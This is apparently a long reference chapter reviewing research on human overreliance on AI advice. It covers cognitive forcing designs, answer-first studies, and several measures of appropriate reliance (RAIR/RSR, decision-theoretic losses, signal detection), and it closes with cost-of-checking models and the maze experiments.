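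That is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than it may seem, because a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not prove that the gains differ. Both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent. But the high group trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the plain ones, while the low group's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy thinking less might therefore accept stricter forcing and benefit from it.

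### Answering first and keeping the answer

Online workers who judge pictures of meals have little expertise and little at stake. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the answer-first design on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. A real AI system provided a confidence score for each finding and flagged those that scored 60 per cent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own conclusions first and could revise them after seeing it.

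Those who answered before seeing the AI's flags marked 65 per cent of the flagged findings as present, compared with 71 per cent among those who saw the flags from the start. The group that answered first agreed with the AI less often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

They also hardly ever changed their minds after seeing the AI's output. They revised 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5 per cent of the number on which they had disagreed with it. This suggests that an answer-first step may reduce overreliance because people keep the answer they already have, rather than because they weigh the advice more carefully. That would protect them from bad advice but also deprive them of good advice. Fogliato and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, and to the effort of reopening a case they have just finished.

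The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start seem to have taken disagreement with it more seriously. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent among those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's output.

Radiologists who answered first did not take measurably longer, averaging 191 seconds per image against 189 for the other group. But they found the AI useful on only 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent for the other group, and were less inclined to say that it had made them faster. With so few participants, many of these differences are uncertain, including the one in usefulness.

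One result suggests that when a case is serious, professionals do some of this thinking without being made to. For findings that called for immediate care, the group that saw the AI's flags from the start accepted 67 per cent of them, and the group that answered first accepted 65 per cent. Nearly all the difference between the groups came from less urgent findings. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

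### Explanations without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning as another sign that people had thought about an AI's output, because people usually learn from information they think about.

Participants compared two meals and picked the one with more of a certain nutrient, such as fat or fibre. The questions came in sets of three that depended on the same fact, for instance that avocados contain a lot of fat. The first question tested what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested what they had learned. The help came from a simulated AI and was of a different kind in each of three experiments, which had 251, 268 and 221 participants.

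The researchers scored improvement as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who went from 50 to 75 per cent correct had closed half the gap to a perfect result and scored 0.5. If someone got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the starting score instead. As a baseline, the last column of the table gives results from the same experiment for people who had no AI and found out only whether their answers were right.

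| Help from the AI | Improvement while helped | Learning | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation and explanation** | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| **Own answer first, then both** | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| **Explanation only** | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate answers, but only those who saw an explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than the baseline group. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result.

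The explanations were good enough to learn from. In all three experiments, people who read the same sort of explanation as feedback after answering, with no AI involved, learned a good deal (between 0.320 and 0.354). Gajos and Mamykina therefore attribute the difference to how people used the explanations. A person given a recommendation can take the answer and ignore the reasons, whereas someone told only that avocados contain a lot of fat has to work out which meal that favours.

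The researchers had expected the answer-first design to help people learn too. They suggest that people may have reflected on their own knowledge and then accepted or rejected the AI's answer without combining the two. This fits the radiologists' behaviour and Miller's later criticism that cognitive forcing still centres on a single recommendation.

The simulated AI in these experiments was always right, so the experiments did not test whether people would catch its mistakes. Removing the recommendation may not be enough to prevent overreliance, because a statement that one meal is rich in fat nearly gives the answer. If the statement were false, people might follow it just as readily. The researchers also measured learning only within a single short session.

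Again, people who enjoy thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") gained more. With explanations alone, they scored 0.388 for learning and the others 0.255, a significant difference. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) observes that such gaps can evidently appear without a forcing step.

### Forcing in AI-assisted writing and planning

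Someone who uses a chatbot for writing may have to check a plan of several steps and a long draft, rather than a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing helps people review such plans. Their 214 online participants worked through five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each task, they saw an AI's plan and a draft based on it. In three tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan that carried over into the draft.

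Before giving feedback, one group had to identify what the AI was assuming at some step of the plan. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked to continue. The researchers then checked whether each person's feedback mentioned the planted error.

Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overreliance between any forcing design and no forcing. People who answered the question about assumptions overlooked errors significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question, but the what-if group had the highest overreliance of all. These results only weakly support their conclusion that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance.

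A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the first. It shows that people who answered the question about assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with people who had no forcing step. The order of all four groups is reversed. The second analysis also shows people being more accurate on the tasks with errors, whereas the raw figures show them being less accurate. A reversal this complete suggests a coding slip in one of the two analyses. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is not firm evidence that forcing helped.

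The exercises did not significantly increase the overall mental load of the tasks. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy.

Whether working alone first is a good idea may depend on time pressure. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city councillor and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. They had seven documents to consider, some unreliable or irrelevant. Some could consult a chatbot about the documents throughout, some only in the first or last third of the session, and some not at all.

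The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging sources. When people had only 10 minutes, those with the chatbot from the start did better, averaging 3.80 with early access and 3.49 with constant access, compared with 2.75 for people who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to write better essays. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. The researchers found no errors in the chatbot's answers during testing, so these results concern the quality of people's thinking rather than overreliance. They suggest that forcing people to wait for AI help can worsen their work when time is short.

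Overreliance is hard to measure in open-ended writing because there is often no wrong answer to reject. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how closely people's writing resembled an AI's suggestions. They asked 47 people to write about a short story. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (exactly the same vocabulary), overlap with the suggestion averaged 0.093 when people had not seen it and 0.108 when they had.

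Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with a sidebar that displays the resemblance as a person writes, and four students tried it. One tried to lower the indicators, while another decided they could rely on the AI more. The sidebar is gentler than forcing because it does not make anyone stop. A trial with four people cannot establish whether it improves their judgement.

### What forcing costs when the AI is usually right

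Cognitive forcing interrupts people on every case, although it can only prevent overreliance when the advice is wrong. In the meal experiment, people made about 19 more correct choices per 100 wrong suggestions with forcing than with plain explanations, but about 5 fewer per 100 right suggestions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also note that forcing reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice.

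The balance therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The table applies the same two rates to 100 meals and assumes people would behave the same way with a better or worse AI.

| AI is right about | Correct choices gained | Correct choices lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60 meals** | 7.6 | 3.0 | +4.6 |
| **75 meals** | 4.8 | 3.8 | +1.0 |
| **95 meals** | 1.0 | 4.8 | −3.8 |

On these figures, forcing no longer increases the number of correct decisions once the AI is right about 79 per cent of the time. This threshold is very uncertain because it rests on rounded averages and on a small loss that the researchers did not test separately. But if a forcing step makes people reject correct advice more often, it will lead to fewer correct decisions overall once the AI is accurate enough.

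The radiologists' AI was right about 94 per cent of findings. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, the radiologists who answered first were more accurate than their colleagues when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 per cent against 96). These differences are small and uncertain. If they are real, the loss of accuracy when the AI was right matters more, even though it is smaller, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

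Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an AI's rare mistakes are especially dangerous, forcing may be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy overall. A hospital might accept several unnecessary second opinions to catch one missed emergency.

Cognitive forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases adds up to 50 minutes. If the AI is right in 95 of them, people spend 47.5 of those minutes waiting for good advice. They may reasonably conclude that checking is not worth the effort and start to treat the pause as a formality. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people assign to language models, cites evidence that forcing can make people defer to a machine more, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

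Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it seems likely to improve the decision, chosen partly by how unsure the AI is. This would spare people most of the pointless interruptions, but it wouldn't make them stop and think when the AI is confident but wrong. The adaptive explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

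## Defining and measuring appropriate reliance, from 2021

Cognitive forcing made people follow wrong advice less often, but also made them follow right advice a little less often. Deciding whether that is an improvement requires a definition of good reliance and a way to measure it. In a 2021 review, *Human-AI Complementarity in Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues noted that making AI systems more interpretable often failed to produce complementary performance. Over the next few years, researchers proposed several measures that could help show why.

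### Why agreement rates and trust ratings fall short

An agreement rate is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. A designer can raise this rate just by making the AI more persuasive, as the random heatmap did in the hotel review experiment. The rate also counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer without help. Reporting agreement with right and wrong advice separately shows whether people give the AI's wrong answers, but not whether they would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

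Trust ratings are less closely related to behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Ratings tended to be higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence, so a high rating may partly reflect a habit of not checking the evidence.

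### Two ratios that need a first answer

To separate the AI's influence from people's own mistakes, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to answer before they saw the advice and again afterwards. They counted only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed, and calculated two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
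- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

The 100 invented cases from the start of this reference can serve as an example. The AI is right in 80 of them and the person alone in 70. Suppose the person's first answers and the AI's advice combine like this:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | What the person does | Correct final answers |
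|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| **Wrong** | Right | 20 | Switches in 12, keeps in 8 | 12 |
| **Right** | Wrong | 10 | Keeps in 6, switches in 4 | 6 |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

RAIR is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 and RSR is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60. The person still makes 78 correct decisions and ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 14 cases. In 10 of those 14, the person had already made the same mistake, so the AI misled them in only four.

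Neither ratio means much alone. Someone who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR of 1 but an RAIR of 0. Someone who switches at random in 60 per cent of disagreements will score about 0.60 on RAIR and 0.40 on RSR. The two ratios add up to about 1 whenever switching is unrelated to who is right, so a total above 1, such as the 1.20 in the example, is a sign that people can tell right advice from wrong.

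Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them. About half the participants also saw a feature-based explanation, which highlighted influential words.

| | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy of first answers | Accuracy of final answers |
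|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice only** | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| **Advice and explanation** | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant. The researchers concluded that explanations had reduced underreliance and that people had not simply followed the AI more often, since that would also have lowered RSR significantly.

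The evidence for this is thin. People who saw only the advice switched to it in 30 per cent of the cases where switching was right and 28 per cent of those where it was wrong. Their high RSR therefore reflects a general reluctance to switch, although the researchers took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the two rates were 39 and 31 per cent. The gap grew by about seven points, but each of the four rates has a margin of about three points, so chance could easily account for much of that growth.

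The study again shows why trust is a poor goal, since participants who trusted the AI more tended to have a higher RAIR but a lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off for example-based explanations. People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but they gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

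Asking participants for a first answer changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made their participants reluctant to switch. Such reluctance is common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

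### Where a joint gain can come from

Complementary performance has a simple formal definition. Let L be the average error, or loss, of the person alone, the AI alone or the two together. Performance is complementary if

L(together) < the smaller of L(person) and L(AI).

In the example, the person makes 30 mistakes, the AI 20 and the pair 22, so the condition fails. Schemmer and colleagues express the comparison with the AI through their two ratios. The pair beats the AI if

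RSR × (cases where only the person was right at first) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right).

Here the left side is 0.60 × 10 = 6 and the right side is 0.40 × 20 = 8. If the person's RAIR rose to 0.75, the right side would fall to 5 and the pair would make 81 correct decisions. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the pair must also beat the person, so switching must gain more right answers than it loses.

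*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that this definition avoids disputes about what trust means. The definition also covers cases where a person and an AI can together reach an answer that neither proposed at first. But complementarity in this sense is a yes-or-no property, so a pair that beats the AI by one case in a thousand has it, however much better the pair could have done.

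Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, therefore distinguish the gain possible in theory from the gain people actually achieve. In the example, someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would be right in 90 cases, 10 more than the AI. The person in the example is right in only 78, two fewer than the AI.

According to Hemmer and colleagues, the possible gain has two main sources: differences in information and differences in ability. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe even if nobody has entered that in the record the AI uses. When a doctor and an AI look at the same X-ray, each may be better at spotting different things. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work that lists more sources, including different objectives and different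 models of the world. That work also warned researchers to identify such a source before assuming that a person and an AI will complement each other.

Accuracy alone does not reveal how large the possible gain is. With the AI right in 80 cases and the person in 70, the result depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

| Cases where both are wrong | Best possible result from choosing between the two answers |
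|---|---|
| **0** | 100 correct |
| **10** | 90 correct |
| **20** | 80 correct, no better than the AI |

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the overlap between human and AI mistakes that a pair must meet to do better than either the person or the AI alone. On a range of forecasting tests, current models did not naturally meet these conditions, and prompting them to make different mistakes from people had little success.

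*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that an AI that is too weak may do more harm than good because people misuse it, while a strong enough AI does better alone. Complementary performance is possible only between those two levels of strength, and the range shrinks as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's. When there is little overlap, even a weak AI can help.

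### Comparing people with an ideal decision maker

The person in the example would have made more correct decisions by always following the AI, which looks like underreliance. But 14 of the person's 22 mistakes come from following wrong advice and only 8 from rejecting right advice, which looks like overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a different standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

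Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. This decision maker always chooses the answer more likely to be right, but still makes mistakes when the information is misleading. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which someone chooses the AI's answer. A person overrelies if that share is higher than the ideal decision maker's, and underrelies if it is lower.

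Suppose the AI in the example also displays its confidence. Its confidence is high in 20 of the 30 disagreements, and the AI is right in 18 of these. Its confidence is low in the other 10, and the AI is right in 2. The ideal decision maker follows the AI in the 20 high-confidence cases and keeps the person's first answer in the other 10, which gets 18 + 8 = 26 of the disagreements right. Adding the 60 cases where both were right gives 86 correct decisions.

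The actual person followed the AI in 16 of the 30 disagreements, so by this definition they underrelied. To measure the resulting loss in performance, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal decision maker would do if they had to follow the AI equally often but could choose when.

| Decision maker | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Always follows the AI** (the baseline) | 80 |
| **Ideal** (the benchmark) | 86 |
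| **Ideal, but follows the AI in only 16 disagreements** | 82.8 |
| **Actual person** | 78 |

The person falls 8 correct decisions short of the ideal. The reliance loss accounts for 3.2 of these (86 − 82.8) and comes from following the AI too rarely. The discrimination loss accounts for the other 4.8 (82.8 − 78) and comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, the researchers divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 6 here.

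The two losses call for different remedies. If people follow the AI too much or too little overall, telling them how accurate it is may help. If they follow it in the wrong cases, they need something that distinguishes the cases where they should follow it from those where they shouldn't.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's hotel review experiment, even the ideal decision maker barely improved on always following the AI, because people's own answers added so little, so the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance. Participants who were told that the AI was 87 per cent accurate had about the same reliance loss as the heatmap group but a smaller discrimination loss.

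On the law school questions used by Bansal and colleagues, people with the AI's help had done better than both the AI alone and people working alone. The reanalysis shows that they had achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI somewhat more often than the ideal decision maker would have, but this accounted for little of the shortfall. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and no kind of explanation significantly reduced that loss.

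In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in 2021, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This supports the suspicion that having people answer first changes how much they follow an AI without helping them judge its advice.

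The method depends on knowing how likely each answer is to be right, which is hard to estimate when every case is different. For their main results, the researchers treated the outcomes in the data as if the ideal decision maker could have known them. This sets the benchmark too high and can exaggerate people's failure to tell cases apart. A more cautious calculation, which grouped similar cases, supported the same conclusions. The method also assumes that people choose between two answers, so it does not fit a task such as estimating a price, where someone can settle on a figure in between.

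### Bad luck and bad judgement

The usual definition of appropriate reliance, which this reference has followed so far, depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the result is known, and that it can lead to opposite verdicts on identical decisions. Suppose two loan applicants have the same details, the AI predicts that both will repay, and the loan officer agrees. If one repays and the other defaults, then under this definition the officer relied on the AI appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second.

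Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate if a person follows the AI when its expected performance is better than their own, and doesn't follow it otherwise. For example, if the AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time and an unsure person is right 60 per cent of the time, it is reasonable for the person to follow the AI even in the rare case where it is wrong.

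Reasonable reliance depends on the information a person has. Someone who knows only how accurate they and the AI are overall should always follow the more accurate of the two, and so cannot do better than that one alone. Someone who knows about particular situations can do better. Experienced photographers leave a camera's exposure on automatic most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. A person may also learn that an AI rarely raises false alarms, and so accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones.

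Another of their examples shows that good reliance does not guarantee good results. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10 per cent of the time. Both always know when the AI is right, and otherwise work out the answer themselves. Avery is right 80 per cent of the time alone and 82 per cent with the AI, while Blake is right 50 per cent of the time alone and 55 per cent with it. The two people's outcome-graded reliance is equally good, and nearly perfect.

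Outcome grading is much easier to use, however, because it requires only an answer key. Luck also tends to even out over many cases. Strategy grading requires an estimate of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right in a given case. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision maker is one way to produce that estimate.

### Separating sensitivity from the decision threshold

Signal detection theory offers a simpler way to distinguish better judgement of AI advice from a greater willingness to follow it. It assumes that each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. The person follows any advice that seems sound enough to pass their decision threshold.

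The calculation needs two rates. H, the hit rate, is the share of right advice that the person follows. F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of wrong advice that they follow. The function Z converts a rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The two measures are then

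d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity, written d', is 0 if a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The threshold, c, is negative if the person is inclined to follow advice, positive if they are inclined to reject it, and 0 if they have neither inclination.

The table compares two invented explanations, a persuasive one that only makes people more willing to follow the AI and an informative one that helps them recognise its mistakes.

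| | H | F | d' | c | Correct decisions if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases | Correct decisions if it is right in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 69 | 69 |
| **Persuasive explanation** | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 77 | 67 |
| **Informative explanation** | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 | 84 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation adds eight correct decisions when the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but makes decisions slightly worse when the AI is right half the time. Sensitivity is 1.0 with or without the explanation.

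Data from Berger and colleagues show how much the threshold can matter. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. This procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 per cent of those where it was wrong. For people who received the advice themselves, the figures were 34 and 20 per cent.

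These average rates imply almost the same sensitivity for the second person (about 0.48) and people who received advice (0.43), but very different thresholds, at −0.31 and 0.63. People who had already given an answer demanded much stronger grounds before accepting the AI's. This hurt their results because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. Using their own signal detection model, the researchers attribute the poor results to both this reluctance and poor discrimination.

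Some researchers apply signal detection theory to the case itself instead of the advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measures how much evidence analysts require before they confirm a suspect. Recommendations lowered that threshold, although overall accuracy stayed similar. A value of c is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state what counts as a "yes" response.

Small samples also create a practical difficulty, because a participant who sees only five wrong recommendations may reject them all, which makes F 0 and Z(F) minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction. The correction adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of chances for one, so 0 out of 5 becomes 0.5 out of 6, or about 8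 per cent.

### Testing the measures on used-car advice

An experiment from November 2026 shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied a multi-modal AI, one that combines different kinds of data. It used photographs and technical details to judge whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high. Such a system normally gives a single answer, and the researchers wanted to know whether seeing the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the details would help people.

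The participants were 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, though not professionally. Each judged 16 real listings from a German website, and three car experts supplied the correct answers. The AI's overall advice was right on 75 per cent of the listings. Participants were divided into four groups of 60. One group saw only this advice, and the other three also saw the two separate judgements, a written explanation, or both.

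Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a correct final decision, so the "correct" column gives their main result. They did not report d' and c, so the values in the last two columns are calculated from the rates at which people followed the advice.

| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall advice only** | 68% | 56% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
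| **With separate judgements** | 72% | 64% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| **With explanation** | 72% | 60% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| **With both** | 77% | 65% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

Appropriate reliance, as the researchers defined it, rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, but people with the fullest display also followed wrong advice more often. Sensitivity was low in every group, and the difference between 0.31 and 0.38 is too small to distinguish from chance, though the change in threshold was much clearer.

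Arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. People who saw only the overall advice followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, while those with the fullest display followed it in 74 per cent. When an AI is right three times out of four, following it in 100 more randomly chosen cases gains 75 correct decisions and loses 25. Following it in nine more cases per hundred should therefore raise accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points, and the actual rise was 5.1.

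The researchers also tested the two additions separately. Explanations raised accuracy by a statistically significant 2.9 points. Showing the separate judgements raised it by 2.2 points, which was not significant. Neither addition made people significantly better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

Showing people the separate judgements made a difference only when the judgements agreed. In those cases, people followed right advice more often (80 per cent of the time, up from 71) but rejected wrong advice less often (25 per cent, down from 38). Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen listings on which the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the judgements agreed. Both judgements also came from the same underlying model, so they were not independent.

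The fullest display improved reliance under some definitions but not others. It improved reliance if appropriate reliance means making correct decisions. It probably also did so by a standard that grades people's strategy, since the AI was more accurate than the participants and following it more was reasonable. But it did not help participants tell right advice from wrong, which is a third definition. No group achieved complementary performance, because all of them did worse than the AI's 75 per cent. The two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues cannot be applied here, because participants saw the advice before they gave any answer of their own.

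### Disagreement over definitions in 2026

The term is just as unsettled in the rest of the field. Even two papers co-authored by Gerhard Satzger define it differently. The 2023 paper on the two ratios says people achieve appropriate reliance only when they and the AI together perform better than either does alone, while the later car study equates it with correct decisions.

In their review of April 2026, Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten used what the reviewers call the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice. Another ten used the two ratios, which the reviewers call the appropriateness view. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to capture whether technology influences people for better or worse. The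 same behaviour can have three different names:

| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, wrong, wrong** | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| **Wrong, right, right** | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| **Right, wrong, right** | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
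| **Right, wrong, wrong** | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |

A person who corrects a mistake thanks to the AI shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial overreliance" in another. In the 100 invented cases, the person overrelied 14 times under the traditional view and 4 times under the appropriateness view. Two experiments could therefore report very different rates of overreliance even if their participants behaved identically.

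The 22 experiments also differ in what they report. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 RAIR and 9 RSR, but only 8 reported underreliance. An experiment that reports only overreliance can make an interface look good just because it discourages people from following the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 also collected subjective ratings such as confidence or trust.

Most of the experiments recorded participants' first answers, but 20 tested novices, 7 used a simulated AI, and few lasted long enough to show whether reliance changes with experience. Researchers designed the measures mainly for advice that is either right or wrong, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on how to measure appropriate reliance on text from language models.

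## When explanations do reduce overreliance: the cost of checking

Most experiments found that explanations did not help people reject wrong advice, regardless of how researchers measured reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of the tasks used. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people who follow an AI without checking are often strategically choosing to save effort. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

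They think explanations in earlier experiments rarely made the AI's advice easier to check. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive by reading it, so highlighted words save them little work. The law school questions were harder, but the written arguments that came with the answers were also harder to follow.

### Accepting, solving or checking

A person who receives advice can accept it, solve the problem alone, or check the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this choice in words, but it can also be written as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let b be the value of a correct answer, p the chance that the AI is right, t the effort of solving the problem and k the effort of checking the advice, all in the same units. To keep things simple, suppose that a wrong answer is worth nothing, that checking exposes every mistake, and that people who solve the problem themselves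 always get it right. The payoffs are then:

- **Accept:** p × b
- **Solve alone:** b − t
- **Check:** b − k − (1 − p) × t

The last term is there because a person who finds a mistake still has to solve the problem. Checking beats accepting if

(1 − p) × (b − t) > k

and beats solving alone if k < p × t. The table uses invented numbers for an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time and suggests a way out of a maze. The best payoff in each row is in bold.

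| | b | t | k | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, path drawn on it | 100 | 5 | 4 | 80 | **95** | **95** |
| Hard maze, path drawn on it | 100 | 60 | 5 | 80 | 40 | **83** |
| Hard maze, path described in words | 100 | 60 | 40 | **80** | 40 | 48 |
| Hard maze, path drawn on it, half the reward | 50 | 60 | 5 | **40** | −10 | 33 |

People have good reason to catch the AI's mistakes in the easy maze, with or without an explanation. In the hard maze, the drawn path makes checking the best choice only if the path is easy to follow and the reward is high enough.

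The formula also implies that people should check less as the AI improves. If the AI in the second row were right 95 per cent of the time, the left side of the first inequality would fall from 8 to 2, and checking would no longer be worth 5 units of effort. Checking would be worthwhile again if a correct answer were worth 1,000. Someone who follows wrong advice may therefore still have a reasonable policy for when to check, and Fok and Weld's strategy-graded definition of reliance allows for this.

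### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five maze-solving experiments with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot (83.5 per cent). The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the mistake.

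The first experiment, with 340 participants, varied the difficulty of the mazes, which were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half the participants saw the highlighted path, and half saw only the AI's suggestion. In each half, 85 people worked on the small and medium mazes and 85 on the largest. People who saw only the suggestion overrelied on it more in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance and made people's final answers more accurate.

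The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, left, up". In both medium and large mazes, people who saw the directions overrelied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. This comparison is a little weaker than the first because the researchers recruited the 170 people who saw directions later and compared them with the earlier group.

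The researchers also tried to make mistakes impossible to miss. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. But a real system could mark its mistakes this way only if it could already detect them, in which case it could withhold the bad advice.

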